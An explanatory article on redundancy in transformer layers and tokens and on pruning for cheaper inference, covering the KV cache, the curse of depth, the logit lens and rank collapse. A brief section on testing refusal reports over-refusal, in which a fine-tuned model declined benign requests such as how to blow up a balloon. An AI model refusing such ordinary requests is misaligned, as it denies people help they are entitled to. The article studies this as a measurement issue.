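# Redundancy in transformer layers and tokens, and pruning for cheaper inference

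## How a transformer processes text, and what pruning removes

Pruning removes parts of a neural network, or of its input, to make the network cheaper to run. It matters most for large language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (word pieces, or image patches in models that also take pictures) and passes every token through every layer in a long stack. This looks wasteful, because many layers change the vector that stands for a token only slightly, and many tokens stop affecting the output partway up the stack. Engineers therefore delete layers, drop tokens, or discard stored results about tokens, and the model still scores almost as well as before on some tests but not on others. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed layers from four small models and found that some abilities suffered much more than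 others.

To see what each kind of deletion takes away, it helps to follow one prompt through an intact model.

### From prompt to next token

The example here is the 8-billion-parameter model in Meta's Llama 3 family, which is old but still common in the pruning literature, as is its 3.1 update. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists its dimensions. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000. A token covers 3.94 characters of English text on average, and each word in this prompt is one token. The model then looks up the five tokens in the embedding, a table with one learned vector for each vocabulary entry. From then on, a vector of 4,096 numbers stands for each token. This vector, called the token's representation or hidden state, changes from layer to layer but stays the same length.

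Each of the 32 layers has two sublayers. Attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, then works on each token by itself, with the same weights for all of them. The design goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, as does the attention formula. The sublayer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens as the rows of Q, K and V, and d for the length of a query:

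Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Row i of QKᵀ holds the dot products of token i's query with every key. The softmax exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives the attention scores, weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Token i then receives the average of the values, weighted by its scores. The formula divides by √d because a dot product of d independent terms has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products would push the softmax into a region where gradients nearly vanish. In a language model, a causal mask also sets the scores of all later tokens to zero, so each token uses only the values of itself and earlier tokens. In the example, the last token ("is") might give a large score to "France".

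A layer does all this several times in parallel, in "heads" with their own matrices. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads of 128 dimensions, so it computes 1,024 scores for every pair of tokens. A token's "attention score" is therefore always an average or a selection over heads, layers and querying tokens, and pruning methods differ in which average or selection they use.

The output of a sublayer does not replace the representation. It adds to it. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, with h(l) for the representations that enter layer l, a layer works as follows:

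a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

The running sum h is the residual stream. Norm is a rescaling step. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies the result by learned weights (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Each sublayer therefore gets an input of standard size however large the stream has grown, but the model doesn't rescale the stream itself until the very end.

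Vaswani and colleagues originally put the normalization after each addition, as LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)). According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), this order causes exploding gradients and unstable training, so "pre-norm" became the standard. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) argues for returning to the older order but describes pre-norm as the default in modern language models.

Pre-norm has a convenient consequence for anyone who wants to delete a layer. Written out over the whole stack, the final representation is the embedding plus 64 additions, one from each sublayer:

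h(final) = h(0) + a(0) + m(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(31) + m(31)

If layer 20 is removed, h(20) goes straight into layer 21. The computation still runs without retraining because the vectors have the right length. But the sum is missing two terms, so every later layer computes its terms from a somewhat different input than it had in training. The harm depends on how large the missing terms were relative to the stream and how much later layers relied on them.

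After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and multiplies by an output matrix, which yields one number for each of the 128,000 vocabulary entries. A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token. The software picks or samples one token, such as " Paris", appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

This prediction uses only the last token's vector. In the top layer, the four earlier tokens therefore matter only through the keys and values that "is" attends to, and whatever the layer adds to their own streams has no effect on the generated text. This is the strictest form of redundancy, and it occurs in every causal transformer. It is harder to determine how far below the top layer this remains approximately true.

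### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

If the model reran the whole sequence for every new token, generating n tokens would take order n² computation for the feed-forward part and n³ for attention, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*. The causal mask prevents tokens from gathering information from later ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when new text arrives. The software can store them in a KV cache and reuse them, which reduces the computation to order n for the feed-forward part and n² for attention.

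Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, fills the key-value cache in every layer and produces the first output token. In decoding, it processes one token at a time. Each layer adds the new token's key and value to its cache, and the token's query attends to all the cached keys and values.

The matrix multiplications that produce queries, keys and values, and those in the feed-forward sublayer, take the same amount of computation for each token, so their total grows linearly with prompt length. Attention compares pairs of tokens, so its computation grows faster. For a prompt of L tokens, *Vesta* (2026), a work on scheduling requests to language models, gives attention's computation as order L²d for prefill and order Ld for each later decoding step. Cache memory grows linearly with the number of tokens.

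Attention's quadratic term dominates the computation only in long prompts. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues could treat attention as computationally light because sentences had fewer tokens than the vectors had dimensions. In Llama 3 8B, each layer has about 218 million weights, each requiring two operations per token, and attention takes about 16,400 operations per pair of tokens. If the software skips the masked pairs, the linear and quadratic parts require equal computation at a prompt length of roughly 53,000 tokens. In shorter prompts, most of the prefill computation is in the linear part, which a method that only thins out attention does not reduce.

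The two phases also have different hardware bottlenecks. In prefill, the chip reads the weights from memory once for all the tokens of the prompt and spends its time on arithmetic. In decoding, it reads the weights and the entire cache to produce just one new token per request, so it mostly waits for memory. How To Scale Your Model calculates that on Google's TPU v5e, the weight multiplications become limited by arithmetic only once about 240 tokens share a read. An ordinary prompt easily exceeds that threshold, but decoding would need about 240 simultaneous requests to reach it. Attention during decoding stays limited by memory at any batch size, because each request has its own cache to read. Pruning can therefore shorten prefill by cutting operations and speed up decoding by cutting the bytes read from memory.

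How many bytes the cache takes follows from a short formula, which Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values. Llama 3 8B lets its 32 query heads share 8 key-value heads, precisely to keep this product small. With 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of 128 dimensions and 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, one token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes. A prompt of 100,000 tokens takes 13.1 GB, not far below the 16 GB of the model's own weights. Remove 8 layers and the cache shrinks to 9.8 GB. Keep all the layers but evict 70% of the entries, and 3.9 GB remain.

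Larger models need more memory for the cache. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama with 80 layers, Li and colleagues calculate that the cache takes roughly 40 GiB for one request of 128K tokens, and nearly 1 TiB for a hundred simultaneous requests of 32K tokens each. Each decoding step rereads the cache, so a request that generates 32K tokens after a 128K-token prompt moves about 1.4 to 1.6 petabytes of cache data in total.

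### Layers, tokens and cache entries

Layer pruning permanently deletes whole layers from the trained model. This removes each deleted layer's parameters, its part of the KV cache and its computation for every token, so both phases get faster. The result is an ordinary transformer with fewer layers, and Dhoka and colleagues note that it needs no special kernels (the low-level programs that run on the chip). However, the same layers are missing for every prompt, whether it is easy or hard.

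Token pruning keeps the whole model but shortens the input, choosing which tokens to drop for each prompt. During prefill, the software drops some tokens at a certain depth, and the layers above process only the rest. Those layers do less linear work and much less attention work, since halving the number of tokens quarters the number of pairs, and they store no cache entries for the dropped tokens. The early layers still process every token. If a dropped token turns out to matter later, the model can use only the information that other tokens have already gathered from it or that remains in the early layers' cache entries. Some methods therefore recompute dropped tokens during decoding, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge in *Probe and Skip* that this typically takes more time than aggressive pruning saves.

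Eviction deletes some keys and values only after the model has computed them for the full prompt. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) defines an eviction policy as a function that selects, in each layer, a small number b of the n entries to keep. The share kept is b/n, and the layers need not keep the same tokens. Policies can rank entries by position, attention score or properties of the vectors themselves. They can run once on a fixed prefix, such as the system prompt that a provider puts before every conversation, or continually during decoding, when the text still to come is unknown. Eviction reduces memory use and the work of decoding. It does not reduce the work of prefill, and selecting the entries adds to prefill time, as Wu and colleagues point out.

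The following table gives the figures for Llama 3 8B and one prompt of 100,000 tokens. The decoding column is the sum of the weights and the cache, both of which a decoding step has to read from memory.

| Change | Weights | KV cache | Read per decoding step | Prefill operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 GB | 13.1 GB | 29.2 GB | 100% |
| 8 of 32 layers deleted | 12.6 GB | 9.8 GB | 22.4 GB | 75% |
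| Half of the tokens dropped after 16 layers | 16.1 GB | 9.8 GB | 25.9 GB | 67% |
| 70% of cache entries evicted after prefill | 16.1 GB | 3.9 GB | 20.0 GB | 100% |

These savings are upper bounds because they leave out the computation needed to decide what to remove. They also depend on how many requests run together. Eight such requests in one batch share a single copy of the weights, but each has its own cache, so evicting 70% of the cache entries cuts the reads per step from 121 GB to 48 GB. With short prompts, the cache adds little to the reads, and deleting layers is the only one of these changes that saves much in decoding.

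Quantization keeps every layer, token and cache entry but stores the numbers in fewer bits. Pruning individual weights sets scattered entries of the weight matrices to zero without changing the model's depth or the input's length.

### Refusal and how to test it

Only tests can show whether the cheaper model still behaves as its developers intended, and for safety the behavior to test is refusal. A model trained only to be helpful will help with harmful requests too. Developers therefore add safety training, which is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary refusals, and it then complied with only 2% of the prompts in each of two harmful sets. But it also declined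 to explain how to blow up a balloon, and complied with just 39% of the benign prompts from XSTest, which are worded like dangerous requests.

A usable test therefore needs both unsafe and benign prompts, with a refusal rate for each. Dhoka and colleagues take 100 of both kinds from XSTest and count a response as a refusal if its first 300 characters contain one of 27 stock phrases. They then average the refusal rate on unsafe prompts with the compliance rate on benign ones, so a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score 0.5. Kim and Kim instead have a larger language model judge each response. They checked its verdicts on the benign prompts against human ones, and agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.81). Phrase matching takes less compute, but it counts gibberish as compliance because gibberish contains no refusal phrase, which is a particular problem when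 testing damaged models.

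## Why later layers change a representation less

In most language models, later layers tend to have smaller outputs relative to the residual stream. Part of this decline is geometric and would occur even if every layer did equally useful work. The rest depends on what models learn in training, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

### A longer vector turns less

Each layer adds a vector to a token's residual stream. Normalization discards the stream's length and keeps its direction, so the effect of each addition on later computation depends on how far it turns the stream.

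Suppose a layer's output has norm (length) 1 and is orthogonal to the stream, that is, at a right angle to it. If the stream has norm r, the cosine similarity between the representations before and after the layer is

cos θ = r / √(r² + 1)

For r = 2, the cosine similarity is 2/√5 = 0.894, an angle of 26.6 degrees. For r = 10, it is 10/√101 = 0.995, an angle of 5.7 degrees. The output has the same length and is orthogonal to the input in both cases, but it turns the longer input vector only about a fifth as far.

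Under pre-norm, r grows. Csordás and colleagues point out that because the inputs are normalized, all sublayers produce outputs of the same expected norm at the start of training. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if L layers add independent random vectors of norm 1, the squared norms add up, so the stream reaches a norm of about √L. The next layer would need an output of about that norm to overwrite what is there. With the 64 additions in Llama 3 8B, the stream would end up at a norm of about 8. A model can compensate by learning larger weights in its later layers, but most developers train with weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

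Because of this geometry, nearly identical representations at two neighboring layers are weak evidence that either layer is useless. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) summarize the similarity between the representations at all pairs of layers in one number. It equals the number of layers, L, if the representations are unrelated, and 1 if they are all the same. If every layer adds an equally large update orthogonal to all the others, the number is 2L/(L + 1), which is less than 2 however many layers there are, even though no layer repeats another. Fifteen of the sixteen language models they measured fell 20 to 44% below this value. Most of the gap came from updates that resemble one another, so real layers do repeat each other to some extent.

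### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame the growth of the stream for the weakness of deep layers. Their argument starts from the derivative of a sublayer's output y with respect to its input x:

∂y/∂x = I + (∂f/∂Norm(x)) · (∂Norm(x)/∂x)

Here I is the identity matrix and f is the attention or feed-forward function. Since normalization divides by the size of x, the second term shrinks as the stream grows. Once it is close to zero, small changes in the input pass through the sublayer almost untouched. The proof bounds the growth of the stream's variance between linear and exponential in the number of layers. If growth is exponential, the derivative across the whole stack stays below a fixed constant however many layers one adds, so the highest layers must be close to doing nothing. The proof gives no such constant for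 linear growth, so this conclusion holds only at the upper end of the range. The proof also assumes independent, normally distributed representations and weights, which may not hold in a trained model.

The experiments are more persuasive. Sun and colleagues deleted one layer at a time from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models without retraining, and tested them on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Many of the layers beyond the 18th could be deleted this way with little loss of accuracy. They also measured the angle between successive representations, and in Qwen3-8B nearly half of the layers turned the representation by no more than 36 degrees. That is a loose threshold (the output in the example above turned a stream of norm 2 by less), so the deletions are stronger evidence.

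BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, showed the reverse pattern, in which the late layers mattered and the early ones hardly did. BERT differs from the other models in many ways, so Sun and colleagues also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where the normalization sits, and found the same reversal. This is good evidence that the placement of normalization determines which end of the stack is redundant. It is less clear that pre-norm explains how much redundancy there is.

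LayerNorm Scaling limits the growth of variance with depth by multiplying the normalized vector in layer l by 1/√l. In a 130-million-parameter model, this cut the variance after the last layer from as much as 175 to about 25, and deleting deep layers then did more damage. In a 1-billion-parameter model, it lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss) from 17.02 to 15.71.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with and without LayerNorm Scaling. To measure accuracy at every depth, they fitted each layer with a small adapter that turns its representation into a prediction. With the scaling, accuracy peaked at an earlier layer than without it, which is the opposite of the intended effect. Growing the model did help. This means starting training with a few layers and repeatedly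 inserting copies in the middle of the stack. On a synthetic reasoning task, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, whereas the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The best grown model scored 18.6% on math word problems, against 13.8% for the ordinary model, with the same validation loss. All these models use pre-norm, so the small contribution of late layers cannot be a fixed consequence of the architecture.

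The depth at which the curse of depth sets in is also uncertain. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found in controlled comparisons that deeper models used their layers less effectively. But *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that pre-norm models kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse only at 512 (a single run), while models with LayerNorm Scaling already got worse beyond 96. Adding layers may therefore still improve a model even if it uses them less effectively.

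### What the second half of the stack does

Csordás and colleagues studied what individual layers do in trained models. Most of their results come from running the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. This is a small sample, but the main patterns also appeared in the 8B and 405B versions.

They measured the relative contribution of each layer, the norm of what it adds divided by the norm of the stream it adds to:

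‖a(l) + m(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. Attention outputs fell most. If each layer added an output of the same size, the ratio would decline smoothly in proportion to 1/√l, so accumulation alone doesn't explain a sudden drop at layer 40.

The direction of the outputs changed at about the same place. An output with negative cosine similarity to the stream erases something already there, one with positive similarity strengthens it, and one with similarity near zero writes something new. After a short run of layers with positive similarity near the bottom, most layers in the first half erased existing features, while layers from the middle on mostly strengthened them. An output that points along the stream lengthens it but barely turns it, so late representations change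 direction even less than the orthogonal example suggests. However, if a layer erases one feature and writes another in the same step, this measure shows only the erasure.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether later layers depend on earlier ones by running each prompt twice, the second time with one layer skipped, and comparing the outputs of all the layers above it. They used the largest change across all tokens and prompts, to catch layers that matter only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the outputs of later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little but affected the model's output probabilities about as much. The late layers seem to make important corrections to the prediction, few of which build on each other.

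A variant of this experiment separated a layer's effect on the current token from its effect on future ones by skipping the layer only for tokens up to some position and measuring the change only in the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. In the running example, skipping layer 60 for "The capital of France" would leave the prediction after "is" nearly unchanged, but skipping it for "is" could change that prediction.

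For pruning, this distinction matters more than the drop in size. The experiment supports stopping the processing of earlier tokens partway up the stack while the current token continues to the top. It doesn't support deleting a late layer, which would remove it for every token, including the one from which the model is about to predict. During generation, every token is the current one for one step, so each needs the late layers once.

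The Qwen 3 models fit this account less well. The 8B and 14B versions showed a weaker form of the same pattern, with steadier contributions from the later layers. The 32B version used all of its layers, and the early ones contributed less than the late ones. It started combining information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64, so stopping the processing of earlier tokens at the midpoint would come before later tokens had used their information.

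### When the prediction settles

A technique called the logit lens gives a more direct view of what the late layers change. It takes the representation at an intermediate layer and applies the model's final normalization and output matrix W, as if no layers remained:

p(l) = softmax(W · Norm(h(l)))

The result is a probability for each vocabulary entry at each depth. Csordás and colleagues compared these with the final probabilities. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two began to converge around the middle of the network, at the same depth where the contributions shrank, and the overlap between their five most likely tokens rose sharply. This supports the view that the second half refines the distribution over next tokens. The lens can miss information, though, because an intermediate layer may represent the answer in a form that the output matrix doesn't decode. Kapl and colleagues use adapters to correct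 for this.

A token's saturation layer is the layer after which the top prediction, as read through the lens, no longer changes. In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) take this definition from earlier work and extend it to lower-ranked predictions. In one of their examples from GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the top prediction settles on "toy" at layer 44, the second on "ball" at layer 45 and the third on "ribbon" at layer 46. Across 60,000 tokens of news text, higher ranks tended to settle before lower ones. The saturation layer varies from token to token even when the prediction is the same. In one passage, the model predicted "artist" after two different words, and the prediction settled at layer 25 in one case and layer 40 in the other.

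Early exit means stopping the computation for a token once its prediction has saturated, or settled. Confirming saturation requires running the remaining layers, so any early-exit rule must rely on an estimate. Saturation also doesn't imply that the model has finished some piece of reasoning, since Lioubashevski and colleagues found much the same pattern, with predictions settling in rank order down to the fourth rank, in a GPT2-XL with random weights.

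"Saturation" sometimes has a different meaning. In *You Need Multiple Exiting* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), it means that successive representations have become similar. In their image-and-text model, with six encoder and six decoder layers, similarity rose quickly and then stayed flat. Even so, the decoder's intermediate representations did not yield the right output until they had trained every decoder layer to predict it. The prediction can change even when the representation barely does, since a small change in the vector's direction may be enough to reorder the top candidates.

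The final layers can also move a model away from the right kind of answer. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models chains of family relations and had them complete sentences such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". In all the models, the lens showed a high probability for family words from about two-thirds of the way up, but the final layers often lowered it again. On the longest chains, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy at intermediate layers but 10% at the final layer, where its top token was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect this happened because the prompts lacked the chat format this model was trained on.

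### Effective depth

If late layers only refine the representation, a deeper model may just take smaller steps toward the same result. Csordás and colleagues tested this with two independently trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B. They fitted a linear map from each of the smaller model's 28 layers to each of the larger model's 48, and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's representations. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model looks like a stretched version of the shallower one, though this evidence comes from a single pair of models.

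Yet deeper models do better. Csordás and colleagues fitted a regression to the benchmark scores of 132 base models (models without instruction tuning), and depth predicted performance even after they controlled for the width of the representations and of the feed-forward sublayers (p < 0.0001). The regression did not include the amount or quality of training data, which may well be greater for the deeper models. Even if each later layer changes the representation only slightly, many small refinements can add up to a better prediction, so an inefficient layer can still be useful.

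In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) tried to measure where refinement begins in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5B to 32B. They call this point the effective depth, which is unrelated to the similarity score of the same name used by Gahtan and colleagues. They locate it in three ways: where layer outputs switch from erasing to strengthening, where the logit lens's divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and where the logit lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final prediction's top five by more than 0.3.

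Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth is a roughly constant share of total depth, whatever the model's size. This holds for the instruction-tuned models, where the first criterion gave 65 to 71% on problems from AIME, a high-school math contest. For the base models, the share rose with size from 61% to 73%, which is not obviously constant. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning showed no greater effective depth than their base models, so their advantage probably comes from generating more tokens rather than from using more layers to process each one. The criteria are also unreliable, as Hu and colleagues admit. For one 1.5B model, the divergence criterion put the effective depth at layer 1 on GSM8K and at layer 24 on AIME.

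Words like "early" and "middle" are too vague to show how much these findings differ, so the table gives the depth at which each study found its change, as a share of all layers where possible.

| Study | Model | What happens | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Relative contributions drop | About 50% |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3, Llama 2, DeepSeek | Deleting one layer hardly lowers MMLU accuracy | Beyond layer 18 |
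| Curth and colleagues | Five families, up to 14B | Lens favors words of the right kind | About 67% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 32B, GSM8K | Outputs turn to strengthening | 73% |
| Kapl and colleagues | Ordinary 1.7B model | Accuracy nears its final value | 75% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 32B, GSM8K | Lens approaches the final prediction | 91–94% |
| Lioubashevski and colleagues | GPT2-XL, one example | Top token stops changing | 92% |

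In the same model, the slowdown begins at 73% or 94% of the depth, depending on the criterion. Claims that half of a model's layers are idle rely on the measures that give the lowest figures.

Studies disagree on whether harder problems use more layers. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this on math problems of rising difficulty or on questions with more reasoning steps, and Hu and colleagues found none when comparing a commonsense test with contest math. Both studies averaged their measurements over all the tokens of an answer. Curth and colleagues used single-token answers and varied only the number of family relations to combine. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains of relations than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. The evidence is limited, but if it holds up, a layer that seems unnecessary on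 easy prompts may be needed on hard ones.

The idea that layers make independent refinements has also met with a direct test. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolate the part of a layer's output that exists only because an earlier layer ran before it. With g(h) for what a layer adds when the stream is h, that part is, for layers i and j,

δ = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

If δ is zero, layer j would have added the same vector without layer i. For larger groups, the joint part is what remains after subtracting everything that smaller subsets of the group can account for. In Pythia 6.9B, an open model with public training checkpoints, the joint part for neighboring pairs grew during training from 0.30 to 0.54 of the last layer's output. For groups of six, it grew from 0.02 to 1.40. The joint part can exceed the output because other parts may cancel it. Removing the joint part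 from the stream raised perplexity more than removing a random vector of equal length, in all seven models and for every group size from two to six.

These models are small and mostly old, and the groups contain only adjacent layers. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, most of the joint computation occurred in a band of fairly early layers, which fits the skipping experiments on Llama. Treating layers as independent may be reasonable for many late layers, but not for the whole stack. When layers compute jointly, deleting several at once may do more or less damage than the sum of the damage from deleting each alone.

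## Why different tokens grow alike, and when they stop being needed

A token's representation can settle partway up the stack, so that later layers hardly change it. This is separate from whether it resembles the representations of other tokens at the same depth. The vectors for "France" and "is" could both stop changing while pointing in unrelated directions, or both keep changing while becoming more similar. Tokens grow alike because attention averages them.

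### What averaging does to a difference

Take two tokens with representations x and y, and suppose each gives an attention score of 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to the other. Without a value matrix or a residual connection, the new representations are

x′ = 0.7x + 0.3y

y′ = 0.3x + 0.7y

The mean of the two stays the same, but their difference shrinks to 0.4(x − y). Five such layers leave 0.4⁵, or about 1%, of the original difference. More focused attention slows this down. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, about a third of the difference remains after five layers.

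A residual connection adds the old representation to the new one, so x′ = 1.7x + 0.3y. The difference between x and y now grows by a factor of 1.4 per layer, but their mean doubles. Normalization discards length, so later layers respond to the difference relative to the mean. This ratio falls by 30% per layer, to 17% of its original value after five layers.

With a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself and keeps its direction, while the second drifts toward it. With the residual connection, the difference between them relative to the first token is multiplied by 0.85 at each layer, so 44% of it remains after five layers.

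Averaging tends to make tokens more similar, but learned weights can reverse this effect. If the value matrix multiplies every vector by −0.5 and there is no mask, each layer halves the mean but keeps 80% of the difference between tokens, so the difference grows relative to the mean. How similar tokens become therefore depends on training.

### The rank-collapse theorem

Write the representations of all tokens at one depth as the rows of a matrix X. If every row is the same, the matrix has rank one, and researchers speak of rank collapse or oversmoothing. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, proved that a network consisting only of attention layers can collapse extremely fast. Let Res(X) be what remains of X after subtracting the closest matrix with identical rows. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*,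 restate the theorem for L layers as

‖Res(output)‖ ≤ (rC)^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖Res(X)‖^(3^L)

where C is a constant and r = 8H/√d, with H for the number of heads and d for their dimension. The exponent triples with each layer. If rC is 1 and the remainder starts at 0.9, the bound falls to 0.73 after one layer, 0.39 after two, 0.06 after three and 0.0002 after four. However, the bound forces a collapse only if √(rC) · ‖Res(X)‖ is below 1, and r alone is well above 1 for a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B.

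Masumura and Taki also trained small image transformers without residual connections. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 64% with two layers to 57% with four, 49% with eight and 10% with twelve, the same as guessing. Such networks are also hard to train for other reasons, so collapse may not account for the whole decline.

The original proof requires every token to attend to every other, which a causal mask forbids. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, found a version that covers masks. Still without residual connections, the distance of the tokens from their mean after t layers is at most

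c(1 − ε^k)^(t/k)

Here c is a constant, ε is a lower bound on the attention scores that the mask allows, and k is the number of layers information needs to travel from the best-placed token to all the others. Under a causal mask, k is 1 because every token attends directly to the first. If each token attends only to a window of recent ones, k is larger. For ε = 0.1, the bound shrinks by 10% per layer if k is 1 but by only 0.03% if k is 3.

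Even the causal bound is weak for long prompts. The last of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 attention scores that add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 0.001, and 32 layers lower the bound by at most about 3%. The theorem describes what eventually happens in very deep networks of this kind but implies little about a network of ordinary depth processing a long document.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas suggested that layer normalization does not affect collapse. Wu and colleagues showed that whether it does depends on the value matrices. If these matrices only rotate or reflect vectors, the tokens still converge to one point. With other value matrices, the tokens can settle into configurations of any rank from one to full.

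*Why "Classic" Transformers Are Shallow and How to Make Them Go Deep* (Yu and Zhang, 2023) studies networks that do have residual connections. In 100-layer versions of BERT and its relative ALBERT with random weights, the average cosine similarity between tokens rose to 1. Yu and Zhang explain that attention passes on what the tokens have in common and averages away much of what sets them apart, so each layer adds more to the shared part of the residual stream than to the differences. In the standard setup, the fraction of the token vectors' squared length that comes from their differences eventually halves with every layer.

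These are untrained post-norm models. In a pre-norm model, each attention output counts for less as the residual stream grows, so the tokens should converge more slowly. Attention sinks may also slow convergence in trained models. Many trained models contain a sink, which is a token (usually the first) that draws much attention whatever its content. The survey *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) describes evidence that sinks have small value vectors, so attention to them adds little to other tokens.

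### Two clusters

Tokens can also lose variety by gathering in several places. Mathematicians study this by treating each token as a point that moves continuously on a sphere as it passes through the layers. Attention pulls each point toward a transformed average of the tokens it attends to. Under a causal mask, the first token is affected only by its own value vector. It turns toward the direction that the value matrix stretches most (the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue) or its opposite, and then pulls later tokens in the same direction.

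Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) report in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* that earlier work had proved this for the first token and had shown that all tokens end up in one cluster if they start in the same hemisphere. They allow any starting positions and find two clusters, one at each end of the axis. Their proof only partly settles the conjecture that this always happens. It requires a positive largest eigenvalue, a symmetric value matrix whose eigenvectors stay the same across layers, and a special form for the product of the query and key matrices. They concede that trained transformers are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly. Their central theorem is also slightly weaker than convergence. It shows that once all earlier tokens have settled, the next one comes arbitrarily close to the two end points again and again, apart from one exceptional path.

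Depth also makes the result hard to apply. In one simulation, 64 tokens in two dimensions had formed two opposite clusters after 5,000 layers with shared weights. Earlier work cited by Nguyen and colleagues found that tokens can stay near a larger number of clusters for exponentially long times. A model with 32 or 80 layers may stop well before the final state, so how similar its tokens become has to be measured.

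### Why measurements of trained models disagree

Masumura and Taki trained GPT-2 Medium, a 350-million-parameter language model, from scratch on Wikipedia text and computed the cosine similarity of pairs of tokens. In every layer the most common value was 1, meaning that many tokens pointed in nearly the same direction. The most common value was also 1 in ViT-B, an image transformer, after training on CIFAR-100. But Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, found low average similarity in every layer of a ViT-B trained on the larger ImageNet dataset.

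*ShiftRAG* (2026) found that tokens in four newer language models became more aligned and occupied fewer effective directions, most clearly in the late layers. The models, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, were reading questions that require combining several facts. The late-layer effect was stronger in Mistral-7B after training for document retrieval, so token similarity depends on what a model is trained for as well as its architecture.

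The two ViT-B models differ in their training, which may explain part of the conflict. But the measures differ as well. An average can be low even if the most common value is 1, because groups of identical tokens may have nothing in common with each other. Rank behaves differently again, since it counts every direction in which the tokens vary at all, however slightly. Effective rank gives weak directions less weight. It is usually the exponential of the entropy of the shares p₁, p₂, … that the directions have in the total variation:

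effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The table applies these measures to three invented arrangements of 200 tokens. In the first, each token is the sum of a vector shared by all tokens and a vector of its own, which is a tenth as long and at right angles to all the others.

| Arrangement | Average cosine similarity | Pairs with similarity 1 | Rank | Effective rank | Effective rank after subtracting the mean |
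|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vector plus small differences | 0.99 | 0% | 200 | 1.1 | 199 |
| Two opposite clusters of 100 | −0.01 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten unrelated groups of 20 | 0.10 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The shared-vector arrangement looks almost completely collapsed by average similarity but not at all collapsed by rank. Yu and Zhang likewise note that a similarity of 0.99 is compatible with full numerical rank. The reverse happens with two opposite clusters, where the average similarity is near zero even though all tokens lie on one line. Subtracting the mean before measuring can move the effective rank from one extreme to the other.

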